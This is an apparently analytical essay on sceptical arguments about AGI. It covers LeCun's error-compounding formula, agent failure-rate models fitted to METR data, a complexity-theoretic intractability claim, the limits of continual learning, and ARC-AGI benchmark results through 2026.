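The history of AI gives the second and third premises some support. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by human specialists. These often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that nobody had thought to write down. Neural networks failed in a different way, by learning shortcuts, statistical associations that gave the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. Mitchell adds that people misjudge which tasks are hard. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, but Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children play, was much further beyond the abilities of machines at the time.

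The sceptical argument goes further than the fallacy Dreyfus identified. He was attacking the belief that *any* improvement counts as progress, and one can reject that belief while holding that some improvements do. A monkey climbing taller trees is clearly making no progress towards a moon landing, because we know what a moon landing takes. Nobody knows as well what general intelligence takes, so the comparison illustrates the sceptic's conclusion without giving much reason to believe it.

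The best reply is the breadth of language models, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasised. One network can translate, write programs and draft legal documents, though its developer did not design the initial training for any of these tasks. That would be a strange coincidence if each skill depended on a trick specific to its task. The second premise therefore looks much weaker for language models than it did for chess computers.

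Being able to do many tasks does not by itself show general intelligence. In 2022 DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could do 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Its developers had trained it on examples of those tasks, so the number of tasks mostly reflected the breadth of the training data. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short AGI forecasts, makes a similar objection about language models in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), arguing that a model has not generalised if it can do more things only because its developers gave it data about more things. A model that finds new tasks easier because of what it learned from old ones would count against the first-step argument. Language models do this to some extent when they pick up an unfamiliar format or an invented word from a few lines of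 instructions.

A sceptic can still fall back on the third premise and say that common sense is missing. That is reasonable, but a sceptic who says this no longer denies that the successes are progress toward general intelligence, only that they include everything essential to it. Researchers can also test whether a given model has common sense. Mitchell herself left the question open in 2021, writing that the field was still debating whether bigger networks and more data would bring understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

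### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models is mathematical. These models are autoregressive, which means that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and base each choice on everything they have written so far. LeCun supposes that each token has some probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers. He also supposes that these errors are independent of one another and that there is no way back after one. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct only if the model avoids an error *n* times running, so

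P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two, about 0.004% of the time. Better training that cuts the error rate to a tenth only lets the model write ten times as much before its chances fall to the same level. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes a slide from a New York University seminar that gives the formula and describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

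The assumption that errors are permanent has a plausible mechanism behind it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that has made a mistake must continue from a corrupted prefix. The model is then continuing text that a competent author would not have written, so its predictions may get worse.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun acknowledged the argument's weakest point, calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one.

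The error rate clearly varies from token to token. Most tokens in a proof or a program are nearly determined by what precedes them, and a clumsy synonym does not make an answer wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides tokens by how much distant parts of the text depend on them. If only one token in ten could ruin the answer, a text of 1,000 tokens with a 1% error rate on those tokens would succeed 37% of the time instead of almost never. The paper also notes that models become more accurate when they answer a question several times and choose the most common answer, which it treats as evidence against uniform compounding. This is less persuasive, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer could be the most common even if errors compounded exactly as LeCun says.

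Recovery makes a much bigger difference. Miranda suggests replacing LeCun's formula with a two-state process, in which the text is either on track or off track at each step. Let *e* be the chance of going off track and *r* the chance of getting back. The probability of being on track after *n* steps is then

*r*/(*e* + *r*) + [*e*/(*e* + *r*)] × (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ.

If the model cannot recover from errors, *r* is zero and this reduces to LeCun's formula. But if it has a 20% chance per step of noticing and repairing an error, the second term soon approaches zero and the first is about 0.95. The model then has about a 95% chance of being on track after either 1,000 or a million steps, whereas LeCun's formula gave 0.004% after 1,000.

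This is too generous for real work, because some mistakes are permanent. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot recover it by noticing the mistake. If a model makes an error on one step in 100, and one in 100 of those errors is fatal, its chance of success again falls exponentially with the number of steps. But the fatal error rate is only one in 10,000 steps, so the model completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. Whether long tasks are feasible depends mostly on how many errors are fatal, and LeCun does not estimate that in his argument.

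Miranda proposes an experiment to test which formula describes real systems but reports no results. Other evidence suggests that recovery is common and has improved. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues report that newer models were markedly better at adapting to a mistake, whereas older ones tended to repeat the action that had just failed. Outside checks also help recovery, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects an invalid step and the model can then go back and try others repeatedly.

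The success of reasoning models is even harder to reconcile with the formula. These models write thousands of extra tokens before they answer. If each token added an independent chance of an unrecoverable error, the extra tokens would make a correct answer much less likely, yet they made models far better at mathematics and programming. This improvement also weakens an objection LeCun made in the same interview, that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token and so cannot think longer about a harder question. He acknowledged that total computation grows with the length of the answer, and developers used this to build reasoning models. LeCun expected systems that plan their answers to arrive within a few years, with a design "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models, but reasoning models arrived within months and still write one token at a time.

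Training a model to predict the next token can leave it without a skill it needs. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan distinguish this failure from errors that accumulate as a model runs. They gave networks a map in which several paths lead out from a centre, and asked for the route from the centre to a named end point. The only hard part is choosing the first step, which requires looking ahead. After that, one just follows the path. But during training the network always saw the correct route so far, so it could predict nearly every step by following the path from the previous one. It learned to do that and never learned to choose the first step, so it guessed that step, before any errors could accumulate. The result shows that predicting the next token can be a poor way to teach planning, even in a simple task, though it is weak evidence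 about models that also learn by reinforcement, where the reward depends on reaching the right end point.

LeCun has not changed his conclusion. In a debate reported by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown pointed out that models solve olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and LeCun replied that they lack a basic understanding of physical reality. By May 2026, he was calling language models a dead end because they cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions, according to the description of Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). This may be a better argument than the one based on the formula, but the formula does not support it.

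### Do agents have a half-life?

Compounding might still describe agents, which take many actions in a row and can fail at any of them. The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested the idea on METR's results for tasks of different lengths, where length means the time a skilled person needs. He found that a very simple model fits roughly as well as the curve METR had used. For every minute of human working time in a task, the agent has the same chance of failing. Each agent then has a half-life *T*, like a radioactive isotope, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

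S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why a machine that can do one day's work can't simply do two days' work.

On this model, requiring high reliability greatly shortens the tasks an agent can complete. The longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as the one it completes half the time. For 99% reliability the fraction is about 1/70, and for 99.9% about 1/700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59-minute tasks about half the time, so it should have completed 19-minute tasks about 80% of the time. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data were.

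Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They had about an even chance of success on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their chance on twelve-hour tasks would have been about 0.4%, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at correcting themselves, though Ord noted that mixing strong and weak workers in one group would produce the same pattern.

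In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which adds one number, *k*, to the formula:

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*).

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the rate of failure (the hazard rate) falls as the task goes on, and when *k* is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for three workers who each have an even chance of completing a one-hour task.

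| | Length of task completed 99% of the time | Length completed 80% of the time | Success on a 2-hour task | Success on a 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 25% | 0.1% |
| AI models (*k* = 0.6) | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 35% | 6% |
| People (*k* = 0.37) | Under a tenth of a second | 3 minutes | 41% | 20% |

The first column is not realistic, since nobody does a task in a tenth of a second. It shows how unreliable these curves are outside the range of the data. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% figure twenty times as long. Ord concluded that the figures for very high reliability, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain on either curve.

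Even the finding that failure rates fall may be an artifact of averaging over different tasks. Suppose that every task has a constant failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others. Nearly all the successes on long tasks then come from tasks with a low rate, so the average curve flattens out, just as it would if agents became more reliable as they went along. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

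Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a comparable two-hour task, because both involve two hours of the same risk. The single long run is more likely to succeed than the two short ones if the failure rate falls during a run, and less likely if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's records of repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall. For the five most capable models in the earlier of two datasets, the evidence pointed to rising rates. In the later dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

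These conclusions rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, above all that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, the same pattern appears without any agent getting worse as it works. Separating the two explanations would take experiments that stop the same task at several points. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that failures accelerate over long runs, and warns that collapse can come within sixteen self-directed steps. But its projection of 42% success over eight steps does not follow directly from its average reliability of 61% per step, since 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The figures are consistent only if they average over agents or tasks of very different reliability, the kind of mixing Zhao warns about.

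The shape of the curve matters less to the sceptic's case than how fast it shifts. A failure rate that stays constant or rises during a task would support part of LeCun's intuition, since long tasks would remain disproportionately hard. But METR found that the length of task at which agents succeed half the time was doubling about every seven months, and Ord's model explains this as a failure rate that halves in the same period. At that pace, an agent that succeeds at a task half the time would reach 99% on it about four years later. A failure rate falling this fast hardly calls for the redesign that LeCun said was necessary to fix the problem.

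### The intractability theorem

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make the boldest of these arguments in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", so any AI built in the near future is at best a decoy. If they are right, high scores by current models don't show that human-level AI is near.

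They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from data under ideal conditions. Her data consist of pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person did in it, and she can draw as many pairs as she likes from a distribution *D*. For each situation, some set *B*ₛ of behaviours counts as appropriate out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than a given limit *K* for which

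Pr[the program's behaviour in *s* is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and *n* is the size of the description of the situation. The margin ε may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some power of *n*. She also doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one shrinks no faster than that. These requirements are very weak. If five behaviours in a hundred are appropriate, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and she passes if her program does slightly better. This strengthens the argument, because if she cannot achieve even a faint resemblance to human behaviour, she surely cannot achieve a close one.

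The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. In that problem, you receive sample bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds. You are guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. You could run Ingenia's method on the samples and test the program it returned. If that program clearly beat chance, this would show that the first case held, and otherwise you would conclude that the second did. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, neither does AI-by-Learning.

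"Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem depends on the unproved but widely held conjecture that no polynomial-time method, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems. This is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P does not equal NP.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that one such proof changes the meaning of the distribution *D*. In the statement of the problem, *D* describes what people do in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method learns every such distribution. Computer scientists have known for decades that some simple functions are infeasible to learn from examples,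 but it doesn't follow that human behaviour is one of them.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so one could replace "human-like AI" throughout with "recognising the images in ImageNet", the photograph collection behind the 2012 breakthrough, and prove that this is intractable too, yet networks learned to do it. One could also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. These tasks are learnable because their data have structure, and human behaviour has plenty of structure as well. For instance, a record of people's chess moves contains almost no illegal ones.

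Structure matters because every learning method favours some patterns over others, which is called inductive bias. Networks designed for images, for example, treat a shape much the same wherever it appears in the picture, so they need far fewer examples than methods that don't. Children also learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples, presumably helped by evolved biases. A proof that machines cannot do the same would have to show that no suitable bias is available to them.

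Defenders of the theorem could reply that human behaviour includes some of the hard cases. A person can compute a cryptographic hash with pen and paper, and this procedure scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly infer the rule from the results. Guerzhoy answers that the data might include the intermediate steps or the program itself, which would make learning easy. One could add that people learn hash functions by reading instructions rather than studying outputs, and that a human-like machine would only need to do the same.

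Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, says that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification makes the theorem much easier to defend, but working AI systems rely heavily on such assumptions. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable, and nobody has proved that it is. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) cites the case as a reason to state sceptical arguments formally. That seems fair, because van Rooij and her colleagues made their argument precise enough for a critic to find the exact step that fails, unlike most arguments about AGI.

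### Models that stop learning

An employee is usually far more useful after six months in a job than at the start. A language model does not improve with experience in this way, because its weights stay fixed once its developer releases it. It can use the text in its context, but it does not retain what it learned from that text after the conversation ends. Several sceptics consider this the main obstacle to AGI. They argue that general intelligence includes lasting learning from experience, and that making models larger will not give them this ability.

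The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent about a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, and found the models decent at many of the tasks but unable to improve with feedback as an employee would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by playing, hearing the result and adjusting. If each student were instead sent away after one mistake, and the next beginner were given written notes on what went wrong, no student would learn to play, however good the notes became. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do, so he was a sceptic only compared with people who expected AGI within two or three years.

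Bouchard goes much further, and in November 2025 put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. After studying human games, it played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Even a professional who had played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for only 23 years, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard argues that learning speed also affects what it means to have a skill. AlphaStar might beat a professional in a match of five games, but over a hundred games in a month the human would learn its weaknesses, while the program would stay the same.

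The comparison counts less against language models than against AlphaStar, which had no knowledge from outside the game. Human players already have years of experience with maps, plans and opponents. Language models also have a great deal of prior knowledge, and often need only a few examples of a new task. Their main weakness is that they do not retain what they learn from those examples.

Bouchard also argues that more computing power cannot make up for slow learning. One reason is Ord's estimate that expanding reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year, though this assumes that methods do not become more efficient. Another is that nobody has the data for many skills, such as psychotherapy or private negotiation, which seems a more durable problem. Bouchard's further claim, that no language model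 had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, is now false, since models solved long-standing open problems in mathematics in 2026. Those models had fixed weights, so a model evidently does not need lasting learning to make a discovery if it can do all the necessary work in one long session or keep adequate notes.

Notes are the simplest substitute for lasting memory. An agent can write down what it has learned about a company's code and read the file before its next task. This works well for facts and procedures but badly for skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the saxophone, which is Patel's example. Developers can also collect records of a model's work and train the next version on them. The model then learns every few months instead of every day but, unlike with employees, every copy benefits at once.

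Changing a model's weights during use is technically easy, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, which made DeepMind's Atari networks forget one game while learning another. Researchers at Meta measured this in October 2025 by teaching a language model new facts. Ordinary training cut its score on an older set of questions by 89%. When they updated only the small part of the network's memory most specific to the new facts, the model learned just as much and its score fell by 11%. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues tried another approach in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They had a model answer with a worked example in view, then trained it to give similar answers without the example. Because the model was learning from text much like its own, it forgot far less and could learn several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones.

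These experiments covered only a few skills or a set of facts, while a job involves months of varied and often contradictory experience. Still, they are evidence against the idea that lasting learning is impossible for this kind of network. Such learning has also been slow to arrive for a commercial reason. If a model learned separately in each company, its replacement would have to start again, and developers have been releasing better models every few months.

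These methods may not be enough, and continual learning may need a new paradigm, as different from today's designs as the transformer was from its predecessors. The essayist Scott Alexander argued in 2026 that even then AGI would not necessarily be far off. AI companies have concentrated on scaling up because it works. If it stopped working, they would put their researchers and money into finding the next idea, and far more people would be looking for it than ever before.

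Bouchard's post has a good answer to the argument that AGI may come soon because someone may have a new idea. People could have said the same ten years ago, so those who rely on this argument should not have moved their predicted date forward because of recent progress. But that progress has drawn money and talent into the field and produced models that can help with the research. It is hard to say how much this shortens the search, because nobody knows whether more effort would help find the missing idea.

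In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel announced that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier that year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

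A model that is good at mathematics will not necessarily be good at AI research. A mathematician can state a problem in a page, and a computer can often check the solution, so a model that cannot remember earlier work is at little disadvantage. AI research also involves expensive experiments, ambiguous results and judgement, acquired over years, about what is worth trying. But much of it consists of writing code and improving a score that a computer can measure. If automating those parts would speed up the research substantially, models that cannot learn on the job might help to build models that can.

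## Controlled tests of whether models generalise or repeat what they have practised

How much a model could contribute to research depends partly on how it handles unfamiliar problems. Sceptics suspect that models mostly repeat what they have practised. Researchers can test this by setting problems that a model cannot have seen, or by altering familiar problems and checking whether the model still solves them. The best-known tests of the first kind are François Chollet's, built around his own definition of intelligence.

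### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and listed what a fair measurement has to take into account:

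- Scope is the range of tasks that the measurement covers.
- Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts.
- Experience is the information it gains from practice.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test demands beyond what the practice covered.

He put numbers on these using algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let *H*(*S*) be the length of the shortest program *S* that does a task well enough. Let *R* be the shortest program that does best on the practice examples, and *H*(*S* | *R*) the length of the program still needed to produce *S* once *R* is available for free. Generalisation difficulty is then

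*GD* = *H*(*S* | *R*) / *H*(*S*).

If the program that fits the practice examples also passes the final test, nothing is left to work out and *GD* is 0. If it is no help at all, *GD* is 1. The priors *P* are the share of the solution that the system has at the start, and the experience *E* is the share that practice supplies. Leaving out some averaging over different courses of practice, a system's intelligence is the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

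*v* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*),

where *v* is the value we place on being good at the task. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task with a *GD* of 0.6. If *P* and *E* add up to 0.3 for the first system and 0.9 for the second, the first scores three times as high, because it needed a third of the help.

Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet said that other definitions might also be valid and that he meant his to be useful, above all for designing better tests.

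### The first grid puzzles

Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, each of which shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no words or familiar symbols. They rely only on knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet thought people have more or less from birth. He kept 200 of the puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

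Here is a simplified version of a puzzle from his paper, in which R is a red square, B is a blue square and dots are empty squares.

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | · B · · R | · B R · · |

From the first example alone, the rule might be that red moves three squares to the right, or that it moves right until something stops it. The second example rules out both, because red moves two squares to the left. Most people soon see that the red square slides toward the blue one and stops when they touch. If the test grid is a column with red at the top and blue at the bottom, red should end up directly above blue, even though neither example showed vertical movement. The answer counts as correct only if every square is right.

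Chollet reported that each puzzle could be solved by at least one of three people with high IQs. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University later tried the 800 public puzzles on 1,729 people, who on average solved about 76% of the easier set and 64% of the harder one.

### OpenAI's o3 and Chollet's change of tone

In June 2024 Chollet said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He argued that its success had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that language models were drawing money and attention away from every other approach. The scores on his puzzles seemed to support him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, while programs that just tried huge numbers of grid operations had reached up to 50% years earlier.

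Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a set of 100 private puzzles, with six attempts at each. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the foundation that now runs the tests, puts the cost at $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at each, the score rose to 87.5% and the cost to $4,560 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. He thought earlier language models stored millions of small programs and could fetch and run the one that matched a prompt, but could not combine several into a new one. He thought o3 could combine them by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, perhaps with a second model to judge the chains.

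Chollet admitted that he was guessing when he said o3 used search, and search was probably not needed to explain its results. Within weeks the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an ordinary transformer trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, with no search procedure and no second model to guide it. R1 also makes it hard to accept his remark that o3 "proves that architecture is everything". He was right that a larger GPT-4 would not have solved the puzzles. But what was needed turned out to be an addition to language models, and it came from OpenAI, which he had blamed for the delay. His complaint about secrecy was stronger, because he could only speculate about how o3 worked.

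ARC Prize tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and did not test a version without that training for comparison. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored only 53% at its medium setting.

Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. His criterion for AGI does not depend on any single test. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This gives sceptics something definite to look for. It is also a demanding standard, since a machine could be better than people at nearly everything and still fail it because of one blind spot.

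### ARC-AGI-2 and the narrow solvers

Chollet predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the next version of the test, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. That version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025 in the same format. Its designers removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying every combination of simple operations, and added ones in which several rules interact or a rule depends on context. The released o3 scored about 3%, consistent with Chollet's prediction. People averaged about 60%, so the puzzles were harder for them than he had suggested, although at least two people had solved each one.

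Progress after that was fast. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limits computing power and bars internet access, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed 85%. Commercial models do not have these limits. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was the best of them on ARC Prize's leaderboard in November 2026, with 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

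It is less clear that a high score requires general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that trained only on these puzzles. Training it and generating all its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in the first version, roughly matching o3's score on the private ones, and about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The network is narrow and can't write a sentence, so a score of 76% on the first version cannot by itself be evidence of general intelligence.

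In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet tried to design a test that nobody could practise for, using puzzles he thought would be hard to generate in bulk. That assumption failed once language models could write the puzzles. The NVIDIA researchers who won the 2025 competition trained on more than 100,000 synthetic ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence.

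Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. A language model that has read much of the internet, including discussions of these very puzzles, surely has more, so by his original rules its score should not count as a measurement of intelligence comparable with a person's. It seems fair to reply that an adult human also brings decades of experience, but then the test measures how well a system applies what it already knows to a new problem, rather than how little experience it needed in order to learn.

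*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that the cost of achieving similar accuracy varies between systems by a factor of more than a thousand. Cost is a rough stand-in for the efficiency Chollet wanted to measure, because it depends on the price of chips as well as on how much practice a system needs.

### ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to find the goal

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. This comes closer to Chollet's definition because counting actions directly measures experience within the task, though the score still doesn't account for anything a model learned beforehand.

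The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level that a model completes, it receives

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs ten actions and the model needs twenty, it gets 25%, and if it needs a hundred, 1%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who had never played the game. Thinking is free, since only actions that change the game count.

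People solved every game, but no leading model reached 1%. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The harsh scoring formula explains only part of this. ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had taken five times as many actions as a human, and a model that finished a level at that limit would still earn 4% for it. Averages below 1% therefore mean that the models left most levels unfinished.

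ARC Prize then examined 160 runs by two models from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the failures. In one game, Opus identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never worked out that it had to line up the container and then dip it to copy the picture in the corner. The models also kept mistaking new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as *Breakout*, guessed that a central object might be the ball, and wasted its moves on that theory.

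Scores on ARC-AGI-3 soon rose well above the early results, which had clearly illustrated the sceptics' view that models fall back on what they have practised. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. In a run at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a compact notation for the rules of each game and used it to plan. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

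The analysis of the 160 runs was good evidence about the two models it covered. But a record of failures does not show that all later language models would have the same weakness, because it gives no reason why more or different training could not remove it. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models began solving the games, but it found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually needed about as many actions as people did.

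Scores on the third version depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI left GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged but let it retain its reasoning and condense older parts of a long session. This raised its score from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The highest scores since then all come from harnesses of this kind. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

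Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. An earlier test supports this distinction. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. General settings seem fair, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and it now reports scores for both setups.

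The leaderboard also shows how poorly success on one version can predict success on the next.

| Model, with date of listing | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are almost level on the second version's grid puzzles and 70 points apart on the third version's games. Differences in harness may explain some of that gap, but a sceptic can fairly say that skill at the puzzles did not automatically bring skill at the games. The best models now have both skills, however, and ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress toward generalisation. It does not call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability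 to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### School maths with the names and numbers changed

Chollet's tests use new problems. Other tests take a problem that a model can solve and change something that should not matter. In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark based on the school maths problems in GSM-8K. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. They tested about 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

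A model that had only memorised the original questions should have failed on the new versions. Most models did score lower on them, but while some small models lost several percentage points, GPT-4o lost less than half a point. Desi Ivanova and colleagues later pointed out that many of the drops were small enough to be due to chance, and that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which made the arithmetic slightly harder.

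Making the problems longer had a bigger effect. Google's small model Gemma 2 9B got 79% on the basic templates, 68% when the researchers added one more condition to each problem, and 42% when they added two. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, stayed above 90% throughout.

The most striking drop in accuracy came when problems included a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. With such clauses, accuracy fell by about 65 points for Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, hardly helped.

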